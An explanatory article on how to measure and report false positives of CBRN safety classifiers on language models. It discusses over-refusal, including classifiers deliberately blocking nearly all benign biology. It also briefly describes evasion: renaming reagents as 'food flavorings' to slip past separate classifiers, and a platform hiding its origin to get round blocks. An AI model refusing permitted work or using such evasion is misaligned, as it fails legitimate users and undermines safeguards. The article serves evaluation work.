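# Measuring and reporting false positives of CBRN content classifiers when humans review the flags

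## What a CBRN classifier does and which error rates describe it

Companies that offer large language models to the public also run separate models, called classifiers, to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to contain harmful weapons content and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The developer may block the flagged text, have a person review it, or both. The reviewers' verdicts are the most direct evidence of how often the classifier is wrong with real users.

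Sometimes the evidence for a classifier is that people read every flag on live conversations and found no false positives, meaning flagged items that are in fact benign. Even this leaves most of the classifier's behaviour unmeasured. It sounds conclusive because reading every flag leaves no sampling error, a human verdict seems better than a second model's, and a count of zero leaves no awkward cases to explain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a milder claim of this kind in an Alignment Science Blog post about removing CBRN content from training data. Its staff read samples that a classifier had flagged as harmful and found that they matched what the company wanted to remove. That check covered samples of training documents, not every flag on live conversations. To see why even the stronger claim leaves so much unmeasured, one has to know what these systems examine and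 which error rates a reader of flags can observe.

### What the classifiers examine

The simplest arrangement has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pair, built at Anthropic. The output classifier produces a new score at every token (a word or part of one), and the system stops the answer partway through if the score crosses the threshold.

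Attackers got around separate input and output classifiers by having the model call reagents by harmless names such as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent when read alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the output together with its prompt, and found that they no longer needed a separate output classifier. A human reviewer who sees only the answer about food flavorings has the same weakness as the old output classifier, and will record a correct flag as a false positive.

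Scoring everything with a large classifier takes a lot of computing, so developers now tend to work in stages. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe (a very light calculation on numbers the main model has already computed) scores all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The two scores together determine whether the system refuses. Over a month of live traffic, the system flagged 0.05%. For 10 million exchanges, those rates would give about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 final flags. A developer who has people read "every flag" almost certainly means the 5,000, and a published claim should make that clear, because an item that the first stage escalates and the second stage clears is also a kind of false alarm, though it uses computing time rather than causing a refusal.

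OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast first classifier that checks whether content concerns biology, followed by a reasoning model that identifies which category of biological threat information, if any, a response falls into. The system scans user messages, external tool calls and the final output at several points in each turn. One conversation can therefore produce several flags, so 400 flags might come from only 30 people.

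Other classifiers run after an exchange is over. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes offline monitoring, which can use stronger classifiers because no user is waiting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also lists monitoring a user's whole history for patterns such as repeated probing in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). This may identify someone whose individual prompts never trigger a filter.

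### What follows a flag

Many users see a flag only as an error message. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* says a blocked user can rephrase, send feedback or continue with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with different safety measures. It also acknowledges that false positives occur and lists some triggers unrelated to weapons: git commit hashes (long identifiers for saved versions of code), Base64-encoded strings and hexadecimal data. These resemble the ciphers that people use to hide harmful requests.

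The consequences can be much more serious. OpenAI uses automated systems and human review by biothreat experts to find and ban users who try to create a biological threat, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. For outside developers who build on its models, it may withhold output from a flagged user until the monitor has cleared it. For the general public, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "refusals, blocks, and bans" as the barriers against biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI has also trained the model to be able to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as high risk. A false positive may therefore delay someone by ten seconds or lead to the loss of their account, and an error rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

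Anthropic lets some organisations use its models without the real-time classifiers, after manual vetting, where their legitimate business requires it. These customers' ordinary work would presumably trigger the classifier most often, so exempting them reduces false positives without improving the classifier.

### Four kinds of exchange

The unit is an exchange, meaning a prompt with its response. We assume that a written labelling rule determines whether each exchange is harmful or benign. Every exchange then falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and whether the classifier flags it.

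| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | *a* (caught) | *b* (false positive) |
| **Not flagged** | *c* (missed) | *d* (rightly left alone) |

All the rates that developers quote are ratios of these four counts. *N* stands for their total, which is all traffic.

| Rate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | share of all benign exchanges that the classifier flags |
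| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | share of flags that are truly harmful |
| False share of flags | *b* / (*a* + *b*) | one minus precision |
| Recall | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | share of all harmful exchanges that the classifier flags |
| Flag rate | (*a* + *b*) / *N* | share of all traffic that the classifier flags |
| Prevalence | (*a* + *c*) / *N* | share of all traffic that is truly harmful |

People mix up the false-positive rate and the false share of flags because both have the same numerator, *b*, but their denominators can differ by a factor of many thousands. A user with an innocent question cares about the false-positive rate, which is the chance that the system will block them. Someone deciding whether to ban an account because of a flag needs the false share of flags, which is the chance that the flag is a mistake.

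The flag rate is the only one of the six that needs no human judgement, since a counter on the server can measure it. When reviewers read every flag, they split the top row into *a* and *b*, which gives precision and the false share of flags if they label correctly. This review does not cover the unflagged content in the bottom row.

### Four hundred flags in ten million exchanges

Consider an invented service that handles 10 million exchanges in a month and whose classifier flags 400 of them. The flag rate is 0.004%. Nobody has read the flags yet, and already the false-positive rate can hardly be anything but tiny, as it works out for different numbers of wrong flags:

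| Wrong flags, of 400 | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 40 | 0.0004% | 90% |
| 360 | 0.0036% | 10% |
| 400 | about 0.004% | 0% |

In the last row, everyone the classifier stopped was innocent, yet the developer could still truthfully report a false-positive rate of about 0.004%. In the case where 360 wrong flags make up nine-tenths of all flags, the rate is only 0.0036%.

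This holds in general. False positives are a subset of flags, so they can never make up a larger share of traffic than flags do. Write *q* for the flag rate, *p* for prevalence and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then *f*(1 − *p*) ≤ *q*, and so

*f* ≤ *q* / (1 − *p*).

When harmful exchanges are rare, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the flag rate is approximately an upper bound on the false-positive rate. Even if one exchange in a hundred were harmful, which would be a very high share for a chat service, the upper bound in the example would rise only from 0.004% to 0.00404%.

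Developers also roughly set the upper limit on the false-positive rate when they choose a classifier's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Choosing such a low flag rate also produces a low false-positive rate, so neither rate shows that the classifier can distinguish a weapons project from a homework question.

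Published summaries sometimes restate a flag rate as a false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05%, defined as the proportion of queries refused, and give no human labels for those flags. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, calls this a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries". It treats the earlier system's 0.38% the same way, although Sharma and colleagues reported that figure as an increase in refusals across all production traffic. The substitution barely changes what the figures tell readers about innocent users' experience, because the ceiling keeps the true false-positive rate at most slightly above the flag rate. But it obscures precision. If the system refused 0.05% of all queries and also 0.05% of harmless ones, then nearly all its refusals were mistakes. Even allowing for rounding, fewer than a fifth of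 the flags could have been right. Anthropic surely did not mean to assert that, and without labels nobody outside the company can tell what share of the flags were right.

A false-positive rate over all traffic is an average, and most of that traffic is recipes, cover letters and code. Suppose that 10,000 of the invented service's exchanges concern advanced biology and that all 360 wrong flags fall among them. The rate for the whole service is still 0.0036%, but the rate for the biology exchanges is 3.6%, a thousand times as high. A researcher who asks thirty such questions in a week should expect about one to be stopped. The Frontier Model Forum warns that filters may produce many false positives and block legitimate scientific queries.

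### How precision depends on prevalence

Precision follows from three of the other rates. Let *r* be recall. Of all traffic, a share *p* is harmful and the classifier catches a fraction *r* of it, so harmful flags make up *rp* of traffic. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, is benign, and the classifier flags a fraction *f* of that, so false positives make up *f*(1 − *p*). Together these are the flag rate. Precision is the harmful part divided by the whole:

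precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Now hold the classifier fixed, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and let only the traffic change.

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

The classifier is the same from the first line to the last. When one exchange in ten is harmful, a flag is almost always correct. When one in 100,000 is harmful, more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong, because 0.1% of the benign exchanges is a far larger number than 90% of the harmful ones. To reach 90% precision on that last line, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million.

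Precision measured on a test set is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. OpenAI reports a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 for its reasoning monitor, so about 35% of its flags in that test were wrong. OpenAI made the test set hard on purpose, using borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology, along with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Live traffic almost certainly contains a smaller share of harmful exchanges, which would lower precision. It also contains far fewer borderline ones, which would lower the false-positive rate and raise precision. The published numbers don't show which effect is larger. Anthropic's nuclear classifier made no false positives on synthetic prompts, but in real use it flagged some benign conversations about events in the Middle East.

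OpenAI's first-stage classifier has a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, but these figures count any conversation about biology as a positive. The 26% of its flags that are false are conversations on other subjects, which the second stage then examines. OpenAI notes that it prioritized recall over precision in both stages, so the system will sometimes block safe uses.

The claim that none of the flags was a false positive is close to trivial as a statement about the false-positive rate, which was bound to be tiny whatever the reviewers found, but it is a remarkable claim about precision. If only 4 of the invented service's 400 flags were wrong, precision would be 99%, and the classifier would have made one mistake in every 2.5 million benign exchanges, including those containing toxicology coursework, thriller plots and commit hashes. A count of zero false positives could result from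 a very selective classifier, particularly one with a high threshold, from more harmful requests than one would guess, or from reviewers calling some benign items harmful, and the count alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### What the flags cannot show about recall

Calculating recall requires *c*, the number of harmful exchanges the classifier let through, and none of those exchanges are among the flags. Suppose the reviewers of the invented service find 40 harmful exchanges among the 400 flagged. If the classifier missed 10 others, its recall is 80%. If it missed 60, recall is 40%, and if it missed 4,000, recall is about 1%. The reviewers would read the same 400 exchanges and reach the same verdicts in all three cases. The false-positive rate would barely change either, since even 4,000 exchanges are only 0.04% of 10 million.

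Finding the cases a classifier missed requires looking at unflagged traffic. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) did this for a mental-health chatbot's classifier, which was meant to detect users at risk of suicide or self-harm. From 20,000 sampled sessions, a separate language model acting as a judge picked out 800 as possible cases. The classifier had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80 real cases. Reading only the classifier's detections would have found none of these 80. Even if all 456 detections were correct, the classifier's recall among the sessions the judge picked out was at most 85%. The classifier could have missed more cases, because the count excludes any that the judge also missed.

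Developers mostly estimate the recall of CBRN classifiers from attacks they already have on file. Anthropic wrote in its safeguards report that a version of its classifiers close to release blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find ways past the safeguards. That result is useful evidence about known techniques, but developers cannot use it to count the real users who tried other techniques. The attackers a developer most needs to know about have no reason to submit their methods.

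Improving precision also tends to reduce recall. When a developer raises the threshold, the classifier flags fewer exchanges, usually the more blatant ones. With a high enough threshold, it would flag only people who ask outright for a nerve agent recipe. Reviewers would agree with every flag, but the classifier would miss anyone who disguised the question. According to the safeguards report, Anthropic aimed for a lower false-positive rate in the classifiers it planned to release than in those its red-teamers (people hired or invited to attack a system) had tested. It also used smaller models for the release classifiers, and warned that these changes might make them less robust.

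## Deciding what counts as a false positive

The four-cell table in the previous section assumed a written labelling rule. Depending on which rule the developer picks, the same 400 flags can be all correct or nearly all wrong. Published work uses four main kinds of rule and sometimes mixes them.

### Four labelling rules

Under the simplest rule, an exchange is harmful if it concerns a listed topic, such as a particular pathogen or nerve agent, so the reviewer only has to recognise the subject. OpenAI judges its first-stage biology classifier this way. Under this rule, the flags that Anthropic's nuclear classifier raised on conversations about the Middle East would be correct, since those conversations discussed nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the flags mistakes because its classifier follows a list of risk indicators from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which separates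 weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy.

Under a policy rule, an exchange is harmful if it breaks the developer's written policy, so the reviewer must know both the policy's prohibitions and its exceptions. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives a short example, written as instructions to a model. Under these instructions, a conversation is harmful if it links biological agents to deliberate harm, gives actionable guidance for weaponization, or enables real harm behind an academic framing. It is not harmful if the biology clearly serves a permitted purpose, such as medicine or defence, and the conversation contains no attack guidance. A vaccine study that needs a method for altering a virus has a permitted purpose, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the method amounts to attack guidance.

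A policy can also depend on who is asking. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sort 542 biology prompts into three tiers. They want models to refuse first-tier prompts from almost everyone and answer third-tier prompts from anyone. The middle tier covers dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and they want models to answer these prompts for verified scientists but not for the general public. Whether a prompt in that tier counts as harmful therefore depends on which account sent it.

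Under a material-help rule, an exchange counts as harmful if it would bring someone meaningfully closer to a weapon. Applying the rule takes expertise, because the reviewer must decide what sort of person to imagine and compare the answer with what that person could have found or worked out anyway. MCNAIR, which reviewed the chemical and biological risk assessment for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, describes two standards the company uses for whole models. One is whether the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and the other is whether it replaces or speeds up expert researchers. A clear explanation of a routine laboratory technique might meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. The wording of a standard can also change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*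 (2026), Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A reviewer who applied the newer wording to single exchanges would call some of them benign that were harmful under the older wording.

The last rule makes an exchange harmful if the user means harm, but the text may contain little evidence of what the user intends. A user can also mean harm and get no material help, or get material help without meaning harm. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a person and get away with it. The question is unsafe under the paper's criterion for harmful intent but safe under its criterion for usable instructions, because it contains no instructions.

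Red-teamers are the opposite case, because they write dangerous requests without meaning harm. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's classifiers had not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, and that the company afterwards had a model search the transcripts for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. If everyone behind those 1,135 transcripts was doing their job, at least 94% of the flags were false positives under an intent rule. Many of the same flags would be correct under the other three rules, since red-teamers try to write what a classifier should catch.

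### One grant proposal under all four

Suppose a virologist asks a model for help with a grant proposal on how a virus spreads between animals. The classifier flags the exchange, and a reviewer reads the prompt and the answer.

| Rule | What the reviewer must settle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Is this virus, or the spread of viruses, on the list? | True positive |
| Policy | Does the policy restrict dual-use research? | True positive, if it does |
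| Material help | Does the answer bring a weapon closer? | False positive if the model only improved the wording; perhaps undecidable if it designed experiments |
| Intent | Does this person mean harm? | Very probably a false positive, but undecidable from the text |

Four careful reviewers could reach these verdicts without any of them making a mistake. More expertise would help reviewers apply the material-help rule, but they would still have to judge where to draw the line. The specialists who wrote the *BioTIER* prompts all had PhDs, and every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. Marshall and colleagues still acknowledge that classifying the prompts involved subjective judgement about risk thresholds.

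### How a broad rule guarantees zero

A false positive is a flagged exchange that the labelling rule does not count as harmful. For a given set of flags, widening the rule to count more exchanges as harmful can remove false positives but cannot add any. If the rule counts every flagged exchange as harmful, the number of false positives is zero by definition, and reviewers can report it without reading the exchanges.

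A classifier trained to detect advanced biology will come very close to this if it is checked against a rule that counts all advanced biology as harmful. But the broad rule lowers measured recall. Suppose that all 400 flags from the invented service in the previous section fall among its 10,000 exchanges on advanced biology. Suppose also that 50 of those 10,000 exchanges would materially help someone make a weapon, and that the classifier flagged 40 of the 50.

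| Labelling rule | Harmful and flagged | Harmful and missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the topic | 400 | 9,600 | 100% | 4% |
| Material help | 40 | 10 | 10% | 80% |

A developer could take the precision from the first line and the recall from the second, and report that its classifier makes no false positives and catches 80% of harmful exchanges. Each figure would be correct under its own rule, but no single rule gives both. This could easily happen by accident, because a trust-and-safety team might review the flags against the usage policy while a research team measures recall with attacks that experts have judged dangerous.

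### What Anthropic could establish about intent

Real traffic includes requests much like the virologist's grant proposal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of working scientists who used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They seemed from the text to be civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

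That combination led Anthropic to investigate. It found that such requests normally came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

In the second case, a researcher used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. All of the work took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic considered the research dangerous but judged the models' help to be mainly clerical. The exchanges would count as harmful under a topic rule but probably benign under a strict material-help rule.

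The third case was another grant application, this time on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the whole application in about an hour. The classifier let it through because the applicant proposed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene. But Anthropic points out that knowing what the gene does is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or transfer its function.

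The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins that a researcher might turn into painkillers or poisons. The classifier flagged little of this work, as the company intended, because it is meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. One of the researchers told Claude to keep progress reports vague about which toxins were involved.

Anthropic could establish what the users asked for, how many of them hid their location, and that several had links to state or military research. It could not establish what the work was for, and it wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". The same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a skilled actor will make the request look like vaccine research. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme,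 where most of the thousands of researchers believed that their work was basic or defensive science. Under an intent rule, a reviewer who knew what those researchers believed would have labelled their requests benign.

A user's affiliation is also not enough to decide whether a flag is a false positive. When the company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The wording of a request is even easier to manipulate. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous scientific queries, rates each query's apparent purpose separately from its hazard and gives every purely defensive query the lowest severity, however hazardous the subject. Anyone who knew of such a rubric could make a request sound defensive.

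A later ban is poor evidence that a flag was correct. The company banned the accounts in both toxin cases without having to prove intent. Its stated reason was that it does not allow use from unsupported regions. A reviewer who looked up the toxin researchers' accounts would find them closed, but they were closed for evading that restriction, and the classifier had mostly allowed the work. The company also concluded that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harms of highly technical dual-use work, and that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities.

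Bettelheim and Owens (2026) covered the cases for the news site Axios in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, relying on Anthropic's account. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm, so the public can do little to check its judgements.

### Flags inside a safety margin

Developers also flag some benign content on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this practice for Claude Fable 5, a model that passes a user's request to the less capable Opus 5 when a classifier fires. The classifier is meant to catch clearly harmful content and dual-use research, but Anthropic deliberately set it to also flag a margin of requests that are very likely benign. At launch, that margin covered almost all of biology. An update in August 2026 narrowed it.

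Flags in the margin are arguably not errors, because the classifier is doing what its designers wanted, and they knew that legitimate users would be frustrated. Anthropic's alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Someone with a harmful request will try to make it look like a harmless one, so the classifier has to block some similar harmless requests to be effective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the prompts that models should answer according to *BioTIER*, and Opus 4.7 only 78.7%, but the refusals clustered in themes close to dangerous subjects. Marshall and colleagues similarly attribute most of the shortfall in such cautious models to behaviour near the boundary, not to errors on truly benign biology.

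The opposing argument is that a flag on a harmless question is a false positive even if the developer intended it, because the user still did not get the model's answer. If intended flags did not count, a developer could eliminate its false positives by announcing a wider margin, and Fable 5 would have had hardly any at launch, when it blocked nearly every question about biology. *BioTIER* itself says that models should never refuse the prompts in question, including those near the boundary.

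Anthropic sides with the user on this point and calls flags in the margin false positives. But its 2026 definition of a false positive is a flag on "out-of-scope" content, and dual-use research is in scope, so it does not count as a mistake if Fable 5 passes the virologist's grant proposal to Opus 5. When Anthropic announced its first CBRN classifiers in May 2025, it described false positives as effects on "legitimate queries", which would surely include the virologist's. False-positive counts under the 2025 description and the 2026 definition would not be comparable, even for the same classifier and traffic.

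For a published figure, it is better to count flags in the margin as errors, because a label should depend on the exchange and not on the developer's plans. The developer can still report separately the errors it accepted in advance. If 40 of the invented service's 400 flags were harmful, 300 fell in the margin and 60 were on unrelated material such as commit hashes, 90% of the flags would be false. The developer would have accepted 75 of those 90 percentage points in advance, but not the other 15. Better training data might remove the 15 points without weakening the protection, whereas removing the 75 would mean moving the boundary.

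### Items that reviewers cannot decide

Under any rule stricter than a topic list, even a competent reviewer will be unable to classify some exchanges. With only two labels available, the reviewer has to guess, and may guess "harmful" if they know that the classifier flagged the item. A third label avoids this. Zhang and colleagues let their annotators answer safe, unsafe or uncertain. *BioShield* (2026) uses a graded harm score for biology queries, which ranks "potential dual-use risk" above ordinary diagnostic questions and below queries that support advanced experimental design.

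A third label helps only if the developer reports how it counted the flags given that label. The Next Web describes a search of contractor transcripts in which 62 of the flagged transcripts came from neither Anthropic's teams nor red-teaming. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but called a handful potentially dual-use. The number of false positives is 62 if that handful counts as benign and slightly lower if it counts as harmful.

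The remedy is to calculate the false share of flags twice, counting undecided flags first as harmful and then as benign. If *b* of *n* flags are labelled benign and *u* are undecided, the false share lies between *b*/*n* and (*b* + *u*)/*n*. For example, if reviewers label 340 of the hypothetical service's 400 flags harmful, none benign and 60 undecided, the false share is between 0% and 15%.

| Treatment of the 60 | False positives | False share of flags |
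|---|---|---|
| Count as harmful | 0 of 400 | 0% |
| Leave out | 0 of 340 | 0% |
| Count as benign | 60 of 400 | 15% |

The developer could truthfully say that its reviewers found no false positives, although as many as 15% of the flags may have been wrong. Leaving out the 60 flags means assuming that they would split the same way as the other 340, which is unlikely because reviewers struggle most with borderline items.

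It also helps to record why an item was undecidable. Sometimes the reviewer needed more context. The classifier flagged conversations about the Middle East that looked suspicious individually. Anthropic found that summarizing several of them together, in an automated step, correctly identified them as harmless talk about the news. In other cases, such as when the question is the virologist's intent, more of the same conversation might never settle it, and the item should stay undecided.

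### Measuring agreement between experts

If two experts apply the same rule to the same flags and often disagree, a count from either of them alone means little. Suppose that experts A and B separately label 100 flags:

| | B: harmful | B: benign |
|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 40 | 10 |
| **A: benign** | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. Some of that agreement could be luck, and Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for it. Expert A calls 50% of the flags harmful and B calls 45% harmful. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "harmful" 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the time and "benign" 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of the time, which makes 50% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond it:

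κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *SciHazard* cites 0.80 as the usual threshold for high agreement and reports 0.96 between a committee of language models and human experts on 360 queries. That figure measures how well the models matched the experts, not how well the experts matched one another. It is also a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of their size. On the benchmark's five severity levels, the penalty for a one-level disagreement is a sixteenth of the penalty for a four-level one. But if a developer separated harmful from benign content between two adjacent levels, a one-level disagreement across that boundary would be enough to turn a correct flag into a false positive.

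People agreed much less in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Five annotators labelled 200 texts from general content moderation, with difficult cases deliberately over-represented. On average, two annotators agreed 83% of the time about whether a text contained usable instructions, 71% about harmful intent and 70% about offensive wording. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. They suggest that reviewers will apply an intent rule less consistently than a material-help rule, although the annotators were not judging weapons research.

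### When nearly every label is the same

Kappa behaves badly when one label dominates, as it does whenever reviewers find few or no false positives. Suppose that A and B label a different 100 flags:

| | B: harmful | B: benign |
|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 85 | 10 |
| **A: benign** | 5 | 0 |

The experts again agree on 85 of 100 items. But A now calls 95% harmful and B 90%, so chance alone would produce agreement 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about −0.07, slightly worse than chance. The experts may be no less skilled than before, but with so few items that either of them considers benign, they have little opportunity to show that they can tell harmful from benign.

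If reviewer A calls all 100 flags harmful and reviewer B calls 99 of them harmful, they agree 99% of the time, but kappa is exactly 0. If neither reviewer finds a false positive, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Their raw agreement is perfect, but it would also be perfect if both had labelled every item harmful without reading it.

A developer can avoid most of this confusion by printing the whole table. It can also report agreement on the benign label, which is twice the number of items both experts call benign, divided by the total number of benign labels they gave. In the balanced example this is 90 out of 105, or 86%. In the lopsided one it is 0 out of 15, because the experts never called the same flag benign. Expert A would report 5 false positives among those 100 flags and expert B would report 10. The developer would report none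 if it required both experts to say "benign", and 15 if one expert's verdict were enough.

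## How much a count of zero shows at different sample sizes

From here on, we assume that the reviewers apply one clear labelling rule to every flag without error. If they find no false positives, the strength of that evidence depends on how many flags they read. Zero false positives in 5 flags is very weak evidence that the classifier is precise, while zero in 300 is fairly good evidence. Doctors use a simple formula for the same problem when they judge a treatment that has not yet harmed anyone.

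### The upper limit after zero errors

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. In the example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent is then given to 167 patients, and none of them has the reaction. This is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because if it were exactly as risky as the old one, a group of 167 patients would still have no reactions 78% of the time.

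The way to get a limit from such a result is to ask how high the true rate could be before a count of zero became surprising. For classifier flags, let *p* be the long-run share of flags that are wrong, and assume for now that the flags are independent of one another. Each flag is right with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* of them are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance is exactly 5%:

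(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this shortcut, known as the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised using it for samples larger than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom had begun to claim zero deaths or even zero complications in keyhole operations.

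| Flags read, none wrong | Upper limit on the false share of flags | Shortcut 3/*n* | Lower limit on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 55% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 86% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% | 99.25% |

The shortcut uses 3 because a classifier that averages three mistakes per batch will still produce a batch with none about 5% of the time. For the invented service, three mistakes a month would be 0.75% of its 400 flags.

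The table also helps in planning how many flags to review. To support a claim of 99% precision, the reviewers need to read 299 flags without finding a false positive. For 99.9% they need about 3,000, which would take the invented service seven and a half months to collect.

Finding one error raises the limit less than people might expect. With one wrong flag in 100, the 95% upper limit on the false share is 4.7%, compared with 3.0% for none. But "no false positives" sounds much better than "one false positive", so a developer will be tempted to argue that a single borderline case was flagged correctly.

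### Other intervals for a count of zero

Most introductory courses teach a confidence interval that extends a multiple of the estimated standard error on either side of the observed share. If the observed share is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% even if the reviewers read only five flags. Several better methods exist, and a developer's software may use any of them.

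The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, as the derivation above did. Its usual two-sided form allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With a count of zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or roughly 3.7/*n*. For 100 flags, the upper limit is 3.6% instead of 3.0%. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero*, a help page for its statistics software, notes that the "95%" interval has 97.5% confidence in this case. The one-sided version of Clopper–Pearson gives exactly the limits in the table above.

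The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* that lies within *z* standard errors of the observed share. The standard error is calculated from *p*, so it does not become zero when the observed share is zero. In that case, the condition is *p* ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For a one-sided 95% limit, *z* is 1.645 and *z*² is about 2.71.

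A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values of *p* seemed plausible before anyone read the flags, and updates it with the review results. Analysts often use a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Choosing them is roughly like claiming to have already seen *a* wrong flags among *a* + *b* flags. If reviewers then find no wrong flags among *n*, *b* grows by *n* and *a* stays the same. Two common priors that assume little are the uniform prior, where both parameters are 1, and the Jeffreys prior, where both are 0.5.

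All the limits below are one-sided and use the 95% level.

| Flags read, none wrong | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 35% | 39% | 31% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 13% | 9.0% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Wilson's limit is a little too low when the count is zero. If the true false share equalled that limit, a count of zero would occur between about 7% and 12% of the time at these sample sizes, instead of 5%. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is better for a safety claim because its coverage is never below the stated 95% and anyone can check it on a calculator.

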